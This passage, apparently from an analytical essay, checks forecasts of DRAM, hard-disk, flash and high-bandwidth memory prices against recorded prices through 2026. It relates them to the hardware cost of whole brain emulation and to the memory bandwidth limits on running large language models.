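The starting price of $40 was about right. It lies between the other two prices, although a drop from $70 to $20 in four months is suspiciously steep, and one of them may be out of date or refer to a different kind of module. Battlepenguin's receipts also fit, with prices of $78 to $80 in early 2006 and $14.50 to $35 in 2009.

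Even if $70 is the better figure for 2007, the starting price explains little of the forecast's error. At the roadmap's rate of decline, starting from $70 instead of $40 delays the fall to 12.5 cents by only 1.2 years, from 2019 to 2020. The rate of decline has a much larger effect. If the price starts at $40 and falls tenfold every 14 years, the rate AI Impacts found for the period after 2010, it reaches 12.5 cents in about 2042.

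The 42-fold miss can be divided the same way. If the true starting price was $70, the starting point accounts for a factor of 1.75 and the slope for a factor of 24. If it was $40, the slope accounts for the whole miss. Adjusting for inflation reduces the miss slightly, to 34-fold, because $5.30 in 2019 was worth about $4.30 in 2007 dollars.

The price was still within a factor of two of the trend in April 2012, and most of the gap opened afterwards. The 100-terabyte target became affordable on a $1 million budget not long after the trend implied. That budget requires a price of $10 per gigabyte, which the trend line reaches at the end of 2009. The recorded price fell from $15 in April 2011 to $7 a year later.

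Sandberg and Bostrom fitted the price of processing over different 20-year periods and found decade times from 3.5 to 8.7 years, but they reported only a single value for memory. If they had allowed for a decade time as long as 8.7 years for memory too, the upper end of their forecast for the spiking network would have been about 2029. That would still have been too early, but readers would have known that a slower fall in memory prices could delay the date by ten years.

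"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" describes its dates as the earliest possible, assuming that Moore's law continued unchanged, and says that such trends "will presumably break at some point". The hardware's late arrival doesn't contradict an earliest possible date, but it does make that date a poor guide to when the hardware would be affordable.

### What 8,000 terabytes cost

Eight thousand terabytes is 8 million gigabytes, or 250,000 of the 32-gigabyte kits sold for home computers. The table gives several prices for that much memory. The 2019 retail price comes from DigiPen, and the 2019 spot price is the lowest that ksec recorded that year. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) quotes an analyst at Counterpoint Research who put DRAM at 20 to 30 cents per gigabit before prices surged. The average and contract prices for 2026 come from the same article. The cheapest listings of October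 and November 2026 come from Engadget's *Here's how much RAM cost in 2020 vs. 2026* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *RAM price tracking 2026* (2026).

| Date | Kind of price | Per gigabyte | Cost of 8,000 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Retail | $5.30 | $42 million |
| November 2019 | Lowest spot price | $2.60 | $21 million |
| Before the surge | Analyst's typical range | $1.60–2.40 | $13–19 million |
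| October 2026 | Cheapest new 32 GB DDR4 kit | $6.19 | $50 million |
| November 2026 | Cheapest 32 GB DDR5 kit | $13.44 | $108 million |
| Q3 2026 | Average across all DRAM | $15.20 | $122 million |
| November 2026 | Retail average, 32 GB DDR5 kits | $21 | $168 million |
| September 2026 | Contract, 16-gigabit DDR5 chip | $24 | $192 million |

The price never fell close to the $1 million in the forecast. The reviewer Zhiye Liu lists a 32-gigabyte DDR4 kit that once sold for $44, or $1.38 per gigabyte. At that price, 250,000 kits would have cost $11 million, and such a low price is never available for that many kits.

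In nominal terms, the 2026 surge undid nearly all the fall in memory prices since the roadmap appeared. At DigiPen's price for April 2008, 8,000 terabytes cost $160 million, about the same as at the average retail price in November 2026. This is consistent with the comparison to 2007 that TechSpot reported.

If memory prices return to their September 2025 level of $2.69 per gigabyte and then fall tenfold every 14 years, $1 million will buy 8,000 terabytes in about 2044. It will not buy enough memory for the metabolome model, which Sandberg and Bostrom dated to 2029, until the 2070s.

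### Memory against processing

Sandberg and Bostrom expected large computers to hold a model of every neuron in working memory "within the foreseeable future", and considered real-time processing speed a more serious obstacle than memory. They estimated that the spiking network would need 10^18 floating-point operations per second. They expected $1 million to buy that speed in 2019 if computing prices followed the trend for supercomputers, or in 2042 if they followed the slower trend for ordinary computers.

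The two processing dates need some correction. A spiking network with 10^15 connections, 10 operations per connection and 1,000 time steps a second requires 10^19 operations per second, ten times the printed total. The supercomputer date also seems to rest on a mistake about cost. In the appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that a 2008 supercomputer delivered about 10^15 operations per second for roughly $100 million, but their table of dates lists $1 million as the price of that speed in 2008. Their formula for supercomputer prices gives 2026, not 2019, as the year when $1 million buys 10^18 operations per second. The later date strengthens the roadmap's case that memory would come first.

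Sandberg kept this view in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), which generated 100,000 possible futures by drawing values for the level of detail, the budget, the growth of computing power, and progress in scanning and neuroscience. An emulation arrived once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. Half of the futures that produced an emulation did so before 2064, and hardware was the last requirement met in 56% of cases.

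This model counted only processing as hardware. Sandberg explained in a footnote that he left out storage because it was "very likely" to be sufficient many years before processing. When he wrote this, DRAM already cost about seven times what the 2008 trend implied.

Processing prices did better than memory prices against the roadmap's projections. The data site HumanProgress gives a price of 3 cents per gigaflop (a billion operations per second) in late 2017, so 10^18 operations per second cost about $30 million. For the same speed in 2019, the roadmap's formula for supercomputers implies about $100 million, and its formula for ordinary computers implies more than $5 billion. Graphics cards account for much of the difference. Sandberg and Bostrom had written in a footnote that graphics cards might lower the price by several orders of magnitude if they suited brain emulation.

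The next table compares the costs of memory and processing for each level of detail. It uses the requirements printed in the roadmap, the average retail price of memory in November 2026 and the 2017 price of processing, which has probably fallen since.

| Level | Cost of memory at $21 per gigabyte | Operations per second | Cost of processing at 3 cents per gigaflop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | $1 million | 10^15 | $30,000 |
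| Spiking neural network | $168 million | 10^18 | $30 million |
| Electrophysiology | $210 million | 10^22 | $300 billion |
| Metabolome | $21 billion | 10^25 | $300 trillion |

For the spiking network, memory now costs more than five times as much as processing. In May 2019 the two were close, at $42 million for memory and $30 million for processing. But if the network needs 10^19 operations per second, as the inputs imply, processing costs $300 million and is again the larger expense. The processing price also assumes that every chip runs at its peak speed, but chips simulating scattered nerve impulses would run far below it.

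The roadmap's view easily holds for more detailed models. The electrophysiology level needs only a quarter more memory than the spiking network level but 10,000 times the processing. Sandberg's 2014 model centred on roughly this level, following the consensus of the roadmap's workshop, so leaving out storage probably had little effect on his results. The assumption fails for coarser models, where memory is the main cost.

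Frontier, an American supercomputer that began operating in 2022, meets both printed requirements for the spiking network. It performs slightly more than 10^18 operations per second and has over 9,000 terabytes of memory, about half of it HBM. Sandberg and Bostrom were therefore right that a large machine would soon have the capacity, but Frontier cost about $600 million rather than $1 million.

Capacity alone would not let such a machine run the emulation in real time, because memory access speed improves slowly, as Sandberg and Bostrom warned. Their trends imply 316 times as much memory per dollar in 2019 as in 2007, but access only 4.3 times as fast. They suggested that an emulation might therefore need many processors, each with its own small memory, instead of a few powerful ones waiting for data.

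Dividing the work this way helps, but ordinary modules are still too slow if every synapse needs an update at every step. Reading a 64-gigabyte DDR5 module takes about 1.3 seconds, even with all the modules working in parallel, while the roadmap's spiking network has a time step of one millisecond. A program that updates only the synapses receiving an impulse would read far less data, but from scattered addresses, which DRAM handles less efficiently than long continuous blocks.

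## Hard disks and flash against the forecasts for 2020

In the third quarter of 2025, 100 terabytes of DRAM cost more than $250,000, while the same capacity on large hard disks cost about $1,650. On capacity alone, the disk price was within a factor of two of the $1,000 that Moravec had forecast for a brain-sized memory in the 2020s. People in the disk industry had expected even lower prices, and a projection made in 2009 implied that 100 terabytes would cost less than $300 by 2020.

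### Kryder's law and the drive of 2020

Kryder's law is named after Mark Kryder, who was chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. *Kryder's Law*, a 2005 profile of him in Scientific American, described how disk density had risen from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to 100 billion. The latest thousandfold increase had taken about 15 years, which is a doubling every 18 months. The profile gave the same rate for processors, yet called it slow compared with that of disks.

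People use the name both for the growth in density and for the resulting fall in price, but the two rates differ. If a platter (one of the spinning discs inside a drive) always costs the same to make, density growth of 40% a year cuts the cost per byte by 29% a year, since 1 ÷ 1.4 is 0.71. The Kryder rate is the yearly percentage fall in cost per byte.

By 2009 Kryder was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, asked whether any other memory that keeps its contents without power could match disks on cost by 2020. For the comparison, they assumed that disk storage density would keep growing by about 40% a year and calculated how much a 2.5-inch notebook drive with two platters would hold in 2020.

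Published accounts disagree about the answer. The paper's abstract gives approximately 40 terabytes at a cost of about $40. PhysOrg's article on the study, *What Comes After Hard Drives* (2009), gives just over 14 terabytes for the same $40. The growth rate can settle it. In slides from Seagate, Anderson (2009) put the density of that year's drives at 250 gigabits per square inch. Eleven years of 40% growth multiplies this by 40, to about 10,000 gigabits. According to StorageReview's *Toshiba Claims Highest Areal Density in a 2.5″ HDD*, 1,000 gigabits per square inch amounts to 750 gigabytes on a 2.5-inch platter, so

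2 platters × 10 × 0.75 TB = 15 TB

The 14-terabyte figure is therefore correct. A 40-terabyte drive would have required density to grow by 53% a year, and the 40 in the abstract is presumably a slip, perhaps copied from the price. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* still used the 40-terabyte figure in 2014 to show that the forecast was hopeless, since platters then held 500 to 667 gigabytes and would have needed to reach 20 terabytes in six years. The correct target of 7 terabytes per platter was almost as unrealistic, since it required growth of about 50% a year.

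At $40 for 14 terabytes, disk storage would cost $2.86 per terabyte. A typical 500-gigabyte drive cost about $100 in 2009, or $200 per terabyte, so the projection implied a 70-fold fall in price over 11 years.

### The verdict on rival memories

Kryder and Kim examined 13 alternatives to hard disks and concluded that disks would probably still be considerably cheaper than any of them in 2020. Their main reason was lithography, the process that prints patterns on chips. Most of the alternatives could become denser only as fast as printed lines became finer, and the semiconductor industry's roadmap set a limit on that.

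They expected flash, which then cost nearly ten times as much per gigabyte as disk, to reach its technical limits before 2020. Two candidates looked better because their cells were small and might store several bits each. Phase-change memory, which uses heat to switch a glassy material between crystalline and disordered states, was already on the market but needed more power than most of its competitors. Spin-transfer memory uses an electric current to flip the magnetic direction of a thin layer. They expected it to be faster and more efficient, provided that someone could make it hold more than one bit per cell.

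Neither phase-change memory nor spin-transfer memory replaced the disk. In 2017, Intel and Micron began selling a memory called 3D XPoint, which most analysts believe was a phase-change design. It was faster than flash but more expensive, and Intel dropped it in 2022. Spin-transfer memory is sold in small amounts inside other chips. Chatzieleftheriou, Stefanovici and colleagues at Microsoft Research noted in *Could cloud storage be disrupted in the next decade* (2020) that the three main storage technologies in the cloud were disk, flash and tape, as in 2010.

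So Kryder and Kim's ranking was right, even though their assumption about disks was badly wrong. Disks fell far short of the projection, and the rival memories still did not beat them. The largest 2.5-inch drive of 2020 held 5 terabytes and needed five platters in a thick case. A two-platter drive held 2 terabytes, a seventh of the projection. *Storage Media Update* (Rosenthal, 2020) quotes a disk price of about $27 per terabyte, more than nine times the projected price.

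### Why disks stopped getting denser

A hard disk stores each bit in a small patch of magnetic grains. If the patch is too small, ordinary warmth can flip its magnetisation and lose the bit. A material that holds its magnetisation more firmly would prevent this, but the write head cannot magnetise it at normal temperatures. In heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), a laser briefly heats a tiny spot as the head passes over it so that the head can write to it. The spot becomes stable again as it cools.

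Kryder's team was already working on this in 2005. The industry's expected date for the first products then moved back about as fast as time passed:

| Forecast made in | Expected start of heat-assisted drives |
|---|---|
| 2008 (Seagate) | 2009 |
| 2013 (Seagate) | 2014 |
| 2016 (Seagate) | 2017 |
| 2020 (the analysts Trendfocus) | 2022 |

The last of these comes from StorageNewsletter's *New Urgency for More Disks-Per-Drive Needed in Nearline HDDs* (2020), which also reports that manufacturers meanwhile put more platters into each drive, first nine and then ten. This raises a drive's capacity but lowers the cost per byte much less, because every platter needs its own material and heads.

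Large-scale sales of heat-assisted drives began only in 2024. The National Academies expected the changeover to take another five years, and Western Digital plans to increase its production of these drives in 2027. Bit-patterned media, in which each bit has its own magnetic island, appeared on Seagate's 2008 roadmap for 2013, but nobody sells them yet.

The engineer David Rosenthal, who designed systems to preserve digital archives, made these slips his main evidence against industry roadmaps. In *Dr. Pangloss loves technology roadmaps* (2016), he observed that heat-assisted recording had taken eight years to go "from next year to next year". He argued that the closer a technology comes to a physical limit, the more it costs to turn a laboratory demonstration into a mass-produced product. A roadmap that schedules each new technology for when the old one is expected to reach its limit does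 not allow for this.

The criticism fits some forecasts better than others. Anderson's slides predicted 1,000 gigabits per square inch in 2013, and the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit sq in* dates that milestone to April 2014, for a Seagate drive with overlapping tracks. Seagate was only a year late while it could still refine the existing method. Then progress nearly stopped, and in 2020 Rosenthal showed a graph in which density had been flat for about four years. The current industry roadmap, reported in IT Brew's *IEEE roadmap predicts 60-terabyte hard drives by 2028* (2024), forecast drives of 40 terabytes in 2025 and 60 terabytes in 2028. The largest drive had reached 36 terabytes by January 2025, so the forecast for that year was at least close.

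### Rosenthal's price tracking

Rosenthal was interested in disk prices because disks last about five years, so anyone who wants to keep data for ever must keep buying new ones. Ignoring interest, all the later replacements together add about 8% to the cost of the first set if prices fall by 40% a year, and 144% if they fall by 10% a year. At the old Kryder rate of 30–40%, an archive that could pay for a few years of storage could afford to keep its data indefinitely, but below about 20% it could not count on that.

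*The Medium-Term Prospects for Long-Term Storage Systems* (2016) uses a price graph by Preeti Gupta of UC Santa Cruz to show that the decline in disk prices had already slowed in 2010. That was a year before the floods in Thailand that many people blamed for the slowdown. The floods destroyed about 40% of the world's disk manufacturing capacity in October 2011 and almost doubled prices. In 2014, long after the factories had recovered, disks still cost over seven times what the earlier trend implied.

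Gupta and Rosenthal also projected that if disk prices kept falling by 10% to 20% a year, disks in 2020 would cost 130 to 300 times what the old trend implied. Those multiples look too high. The gap was sevenfold in 2014, so it could reach them by 2020 only if the old trend halved prices every year, which is faster than the 30–40% annual fall that Rosenthal gives for the period before 2010. If prices had fallen by 40% a year under the old trend, the gap in 2020 would have been about 40-fold to 80-fold.

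The projected prices were fairly accurate. Rosenthal later compared them with what Backblaze, an online backup company, had paid for disks in bulk. The company paid around 5 cents per gigabyte in 2013 and about half that in 2017. This was a fall of 16% a year, between the two projected rates. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes about 13 years, close to the 14 years AI Impacts found for DRAM after 2010.

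The table continues the record to 2026. Small differences between rows mean little, because the drives vary in size and the buyers vary in bargaining power.

| Date | Kind of price | Disk price per terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Typical 500 GB drive | $200 |
| 2013 | Backblaze, bulk purchases | about $50 |
| 2017 | Backblaze, bulk purchases | about $25 |
| November 2020 | Conventional drives | $27 |
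| Q3 2025 | 30 TB data-centre drive | $16.50 |
| September 2025 | 8 TB drive, retail | $25 |
| August 2026 | 30 TB data-centre drive | $40.50 |
| September 2026 | 8 TB drive, retail | $50 |

Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* gives the prices of the 30-terabyte drive, and Shanklin's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (2026) gives those of the 8-terabyte drive. In a single year, AI companies' demand for storage raised disk prices more than the Thai floods had. TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026) reported in June that contract prices had risen for five quarters in a row.

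Disk prices may take longer to fall than chip prices. Seagate and Western Digital have sold their output of large drives through 2027, and some of the agreements run into 2028. 24tv.ua's *Цены на накопители будут расти еще год* (2026) adds that Seagate plans no new factories and that a marked fall in disk prices is unlikely before 2028.

### How flash escaped its limit

Flash stores a bit as electric charge trapped in a transistor. In 2009 all the cells lay side by side on the surface of the chip, so the only way to fit in more was to shrink them. Smaller cells hold fewer electrons and interfere more with their neighbours, and Kryder and Kim correctly predicted that this would limit flash with a single layer of cells.

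Chipmakers got around it by stacking cells vertically, starting with Samsung in 2013. They deposit dozens of thin layers on a wafer, etch narrow holes down through the stack, and line each hole with a film that traps charge. Every place where a hole passes through a conducting layer becomes a memory cell, so one round of etching creates cells in all the layers. Adding layers increases capacity without finer lines, so chipmakers could even go back to larger, more reliable cells.

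By 2016 flash had overtaken disks in density. CIO's *Flash memory's density surpasses hard drives for first time* (2016) reports that Micron had reached 2,770 gigabits per square inch in the laboratory, against about 1,300 for the densest disks. An executive at the flash maker SanDisk predicted that flash would "very soon" be cheaper than disk. Rosenthal disagreed, and so far flash has not become cheaper. He argued that a single factory for layered flash could cost $10 billion, which nobody would earn back by selling storage at disk prices. A square inch of finished silicon also costs far more than a square inch of coated platter.

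The second way to fit more data on a chip is to store several bits in each cell. A cell that holds n bits must distinguish 2^n levels of charge, so three bits take eight levels and four take sixteen. Each extra bit doubles the number of levels but adds proportionally less capacity. The fourth bit adds a third, and a fifth would add only a quarter. Narrower gaps between levels also make a cell slower to write and quicker to wear out.

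Extra layers bring smaller savings too. Suppose that a wafer costs a fixed amount F plus an amount v for every layer, and that it has L layers. The cost per bit is then proportional to

(F + v × L) ÷ L = F ÷ L + v

As L grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same. For example, if F equaled the cost of 100 layers, going from 50 to 100 layers would cut the cost per bit by a third, but going from 200 to 400 would cut it by only a sixth. Real chips probably save less than this, because v also rises. Deep, narrow holes are hard to etch straight, so makers now build tall chips in sections and etch each one separately. SK hynix's 321-layer chip of 2024 needed three such rounds, which gives up part of the advantage of making all the cells at once.

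### Flash prices in 2025 and 2026

Long-term price records are patchier for flash than for disk. Stanford's dataset has only four approximate flash prices for 2010 to 2016. In late 2020, when Micron brought out its 176-layer chip, the lowest possible cost of the flash in a drive was about $85 per terabyte. In the third quarter of 2025, a finished 30-terabyte data-centre drive sold for $3,460, or $115 per terabyte.

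The DRAM shortage then spread to flash. TrendForce reports that flash contract prices rose by 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026, 70–75% in the second and 10–15% in the third, about a threefold increase in all. The 30-terabyte drive reached $22,600 in August, or $753 per terabyte. Consumer drive prices rose less. SlashGear's *When Could SSD And HDD Prices Finally Come Down* (2026) gives $259 for a popular 1-terabyte model that had sold for $60 a couple of years earlier. UA.News' *Amazon US memory and storage prices rise by 85–553%* (2026) reports that another model rose from $100 to $392.

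Flash prices began to fall in November 2026, which Han (2026), in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*, called a turning point after roughly 18 months of rises. TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) reported the drop in spot prices. CNews' *Кристаллы NAND для смартфонов и ПК подешевели на 32% за квартал* (2026) cites a Bank of America figure of $24.90 for a one-terabit chip, or $195 per terabyte, 19% less than a quarter earlier. Phone and PC makers had cut the storage in their products, and the Chinese manufacturer YMTC was selling cheaply to win customers.

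Flash should become cheaper sooner than DRAM. According to UDN's *NAND Flash明年供需反轉* (2026), TrendForce expects supply to grow by 25–30% in 2027, faster than demand, and contract prices to fall in every product category from the second quarter. Six companies compete in flash, twice as many as dominate DRAM, which probably helps push prices down. Prices for data-centre drives may take longer to fall because American cloud companies are still increasing their orders.

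### Handy's twentyfold gap

In January 2010 Jim Handy of the consultancy Objective Analysis forecast that a gigabyte of flash in a solid-state drive would keep costing about 20 times as much as a gigabyte of disk for the next 20 years. *SSD and HDD Economic Forecast* (Leibson, 2010) reports that Handy assumed disks and flash would both double in capacity every year or two, and that some other chip would continue the trend when flash stopped improving. Both prices would then fall at the same rate, so the ratio between them would stay constant.

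| Date | Products compared | Disk per terabyte | Flash per terabyte | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Conventional disk, flash chips alone | $27 | $85 | 3.1 |
| Q3 2025 | 30 TB data-centre drives | $16.50 | $115 | 7.0 |
| August 2026 | 30 TB data-centre drives | $40.50 | $753 | 18.6 |
| September 2025 | 18 TB disk, 1 TB consumer SSD | €16 | €50 | 3.1 |
| September 2026 | The same two products | €48 | €144 | 3.0 |

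The ratio has not been stable, and for most of the period it was well below 20. It returned to Handy's number only for data-centre drives, during the shortage. The data-centre prices come from an index by VDURA, which sells systems combining flash with disk and so benefits when flash looks expensive. VDURA puts the peak at 23.2, in the first quarter of 2026, but it had raised its flash price for that quarter from the $10,950 it first published to $17,500. At the original price, the peak would have been about 14.5. In shops, where disks and flash both roughly tripled in price within a year, the ratio barely moved from three.

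Handy was right that disks would remain the cheapest storage, but his growth rates were far too optimistic, and for a brain-sized store they matter more than the ratio of flash to disk prices. He expected $10 of flash to hold 10 million songs by 2026 or 2027, up from a thousand in 2010. At 5 megabytes a song, that is 50 terabytes, so the 100-terabyte target would have cost $20. At the chip price of November 2026, $10 buys about 51 gigabytes, or 10,000 songs. The amount of flash a dollar buys has grown tenfold since his forecast, not the ten-thousandfold he expected. Even at the lowest consumer prices before the surge, it had grown only about 30-fold.

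### The price of storing a brain's worth of data

In 2015 AI Impacts multiplied its range of 10 to 100 terabytes for the brain by a storage price of around $30 per terabyte, which gave a cost of $300 to $3,000. The same calculation with newer prices gives:

| Storage | Price per terabyte | 10 TB | 100 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' estimate, 2015 | $30 | $300 | $3,000 |
| 30 TB disk, Q3 2025 | $16.50 | $165 | $1,650 |
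| 30 TB disk, August 2026 | $40.50 | $405 | $4,050 |
| 8 TB disk, retail, September 2026 | $50 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Flash chips, spot, November 2026 | $195 | $1,950 | $19,500 |
| 1 TB SSD, retail, November 2026 | $259 | $2,590 | $25,900 |
| 30 TB data-centre SSD, August 2026 | $753 | $7,530 | $75,300 |

The estimate has hardly changed in 11 years. On disk, the range is now about $400 to $5,000. American consumer prices have risen by around 40% since 2015, so in real terms a terabyte on a large disk costs about what it did then. Some buyers pay more than the prices in the table because they have no long-term contract and must buy disks on the spot market.

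These prices also cover only one copy of the data, and disks fail. Facebook's system for less frequently used files, which Rosenthal describes, used 2.1 bytes of disk for every byte of data so that the data would survive the loss of a drive or a whole data centre. With the same protection, 100 terabytes would cost about $8,500 at the August 2026 price.

AI Impacts also spread the storage cost over a five-year life, which gave 0.7 to 7 cents an hour. At the August 2026 price, 100 terabytes on disk costs about 9 cents an hour. The group put the cost of matching the brain's computation at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, based on how fast computers pass signals around a network, so storage was a negligible part of the total. That conclusion still holds if the disks only have to keep the data, but it may not hold if a network has to run from them.

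### What slow storage can do for a neural network

Disk storage of 100 terabytes can hold the weights of a hundred models with a trillion one-byte parameters each. Loading one of these models into faster memory takes about an hour from a single large hard disk, which reads about 0.27 gigabytes per second, or two to three minutes from a good consumer SSD, which reads about 7 gigabytes per second.

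Disks and flash also hold the training text, saved copies of the weights, and material that a model can look up while it answers. UDN reports that TrendForce expects the amount of flash in data-centre SSDs to grow by more than 80% in 2026, with buyers now more interested in running models than in training them. Much of the demand is for vector databases, which find passages of text by their meaning. UDN's *集邦：第3季全球前五大NAND品牌營收季增25.2% Kioxia重回第三名* (2026) also names demand for flash to hold key-value caches, the intermediate results of earlier text. Slow storage suits these jobs because each answer needs only a small part of the stored data. A fact in a vector database takes up no parameters, so a model that can look things up may need fewer of them.

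Hard disks are too slow for generating text directly from them. Four 30-terabyte disks hold 100 trillion one-byte weights and take about 26 hours to read them all, so a model that used every weight for each token would produce about one token a day. Larger disks make this worse. Tom's Hardware's *60TB hard drives arriving in 2028 according to industry roadmap* notes that the platters will keep turning at 7,200 revolutions a minute and that no real improvement in the time to find data is in sight, so the number of separate reads per second per terabyte will keep falling.

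Many small drives working in parallel can read data faster than a few large ones. A hundred 1-terabyte SSDs cost $25,900 and could read the whole network in just under two and a half minutes. If the model used only 3% of its weights for each token, as Kimi K2 does, and the drives shared the reading evenly, each token would take four or five seconds. That is slow for a conversation but might be fast enough for work that can run overnight, especially if one pass over the weights serves many requests.

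Reading all 100 terabytes every second would take about 14,000 of these SSDs, at a cost of $3.7 million, or 370,000 hard disks, at a cost of $450 million. The same amount of DRAM costs $1.5 million at the average price of late 2026 and takes only slightly longer than a second to read. DRAM is therefore cheaper for a network that has to use all its weights every second, even though it costs more per gigabyte.

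Training is even more demanding, because it changes the weights at every step and a large model needs many thousands of steps. Flash cells typically wear out after a thousand to a few thousand rewrites, so drives holding the working copy of the weights would fail before training finished. Hard disks can withstand the rewriting, but four of them would need more than two days to read and rewrite the weights once, so 10,000 steps would take nearly 60 years.

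## High-bandwidth memory and the cost of running very large models

Disks and flash can store 100 terabytes of weights cheaply, but a network that uses all its weights many times a second needs much faster memory. Developers keep the weights of large models in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of AI accelerators. About 350 Nvidia B300 accelerators together hold 100 terabytes of HBM and cost roughly $15 million. A large AI company can easily afford that, but HBM has stopped getting cheaper per bit.

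### Why bandwidth limits speed

Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI hardware, estimated how many tokens the world's accelerators could produce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) divides a language model's work into two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, so each weight the processor fetches serves thousands of tokens. In the second, called decoding, each token of the answer needs its own read of the weights. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so each step takes about as long as the slower of the two:

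time per step = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes read ÷ bandwidth)

Take a rack of 72 B300 accelerators, which Nvidia sells as the GB300 NVL72. It has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, reads 576 terabytes per second and can do about 10^18 four-bit operations per second. It therefore has time for about 1,900 operations for every byte it reads. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, and a byte holds two 4-bit weights, so a single user needs only four operations per byte. If the model uses every weight for every token, the processors are idle more than 99% of the time. (Chips that do the arithmetic inside the memory itself avoid most of this reading.)

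Serving many users together uses up the idle time. In this example, about 470 users could share each pass over the weights before the arithmetic took as long as the reading, and up to that point extra users would add almost nothing to the cost of running the model.

Epoch AI's main example is Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. One rack can read it in 0.87 milliseconds. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, sharing each read of the weights among more users stops helping at about 870 users on the slightly older GB200 rack. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, it stops helping at 130, because longer texts need more arithmetic. Each user also needs a separate key-value cache, which takes up about 0.28 gigabytes at the shorter length. For 870 users, the caches add up to about 240 gigabytes, so the rack reads about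 50% more than it would for the weights alone.

Another method, speculative decoding, gets several tokens from each read of the large model's weights. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding throughput when memory bandwidth is the limit.

Actual machines are slower than these calculations suggest. When Epoch AI fitted its performance model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related language model, the best fit used 30% of the stated bandwidth, 65% of the stated arithmetic speed and a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 30% also reflects time the accelerators spend exchanging results. An earlier Epoch AI study found that serving speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, partly because of network delays, so doubling the bandwidth would raise the speed by about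 26%.

### How HBM is built

A memory's bandwidth is the number of data pins multiplied by the speed of each pin. A DDR5 module with 64 data pins at 6.4 gigabits per second delivers 64 × 6.4 ÷ 8, or 51 gigabytes per second. An HBM4 stack at the same pin speed delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second because it has 2,048 pins. TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26* (2026) reports that Nvidia raised its pin-speed requirement for the Rubin accelerator to above 11 gigabits per second, or about 2,800 gigabytes per second per stack.

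An ordinary circuit board has no room for thousands of wires to each memory device. HBM makers therefore grind DRAM chips very thin, stack 8 to 16 of them, and connect them with vertical wires that run through the silicon. A chip at the base of the stack passes data in and out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how the chipmaker TSMC then places the stacks and the processor side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of wiring with short, dense connections.

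Each of these steps raises the cost per bit. The vertical wires and wide interface take up silicon that could have held memory cells. Micron said in 2024 that HBM3E used about three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5. Stacking also lowers yield, since one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of working after assembly, about 89% of 12-layer stacks will work. HBM4 adds a more expensive base chip. Notebookcheck reports that SK hynix's production costs would rise by 50% because TSMC makes this chip.

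Profit also accounts for some of the price difference. In *Five Fun HBM Facts*, the newsletter author mkwsemiconductors estimates that HBM3 costs about four times as much to make as DDR5 and sells for about six times as much. Sebastien Naji of the investment bank William Blair puts the price at three to four times that of ordinary DRAM, with a gross margin of 55–65% compared with a historical 25–45%. Both estimates assume DRAM prices closer to normal than those of late 2026.

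### Capacity, bandwidth and arithmetic

The next table covers Nvidia's main accelerators over ten years. The figures for the H100, H200 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and those for the P100 and A100 are Nvidia's specifications. Rubin's capacity comes from Turing Post. Rubin's bandwidth comes from AI Chip Wars (2026), a less dependable source, but eight stacks at the speed Nvidia asked for would deliver about the same bandwidth.

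| Accelerator | HBM capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 16 GB | 0.73 TB/s | 22 ms |
| A100, larger version (2020) | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 39 ms |
| H100 (2022) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms |
| H200 (2024) | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 29 ms |
| B200 (2024) | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 23 ms |
| B300 (2025) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 36 ms |
| Rubin (2026) | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 13 ms |

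The capacity and bandwidth of accelerator memory have grown roughly together. Accelerators have always been able to read their whole memory in a few hundredths of a second, while the general-purpose computers Moravec studied consistently took about one second. If a model fills the memory and uses every weight, each user can get at most 25 to 75 tokens a second.

*AI and Memory Wall* (2024), by Amir Gholami and colleagues, reports that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 1.6 every two years. Over the whole period, that compounds to a gap of more than 500-fold. Wing VC's *The AI Memory Stack* (2026) repeats the same rates.

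The gap per dollar matters more for forecasts. According to Epoch AI, a GB300 accelerator costs 5.5 times the P100's launch price after inflation and delivers about 200 times the performance, adjusted for number format. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the P100's price as $5,700, which is about $7,700 in 2025 dollars. This implies a price of about $42,000 for the GB300. Dividing the gains in the table by the 5.5-fold price increase gives:

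| What a dollar of accelerator buys | Growth from 2016 to 2025 | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 37-fold | 5.7 |
| Memory capacity | 3.3-fold | 17.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2-fold | 30 |

Two accelerators are weak evidence of a trend, and their prices include Nvidia's profit. But the arithmetic row shows growth of 49% a year, the same rate that Epoch AI found for all AI chips sold since 2023. If memory capacity per dollar had grown at the roadmap's rate of tenfold every 4.8 years, it would have increased 75-fold instead of 3.3-fold.

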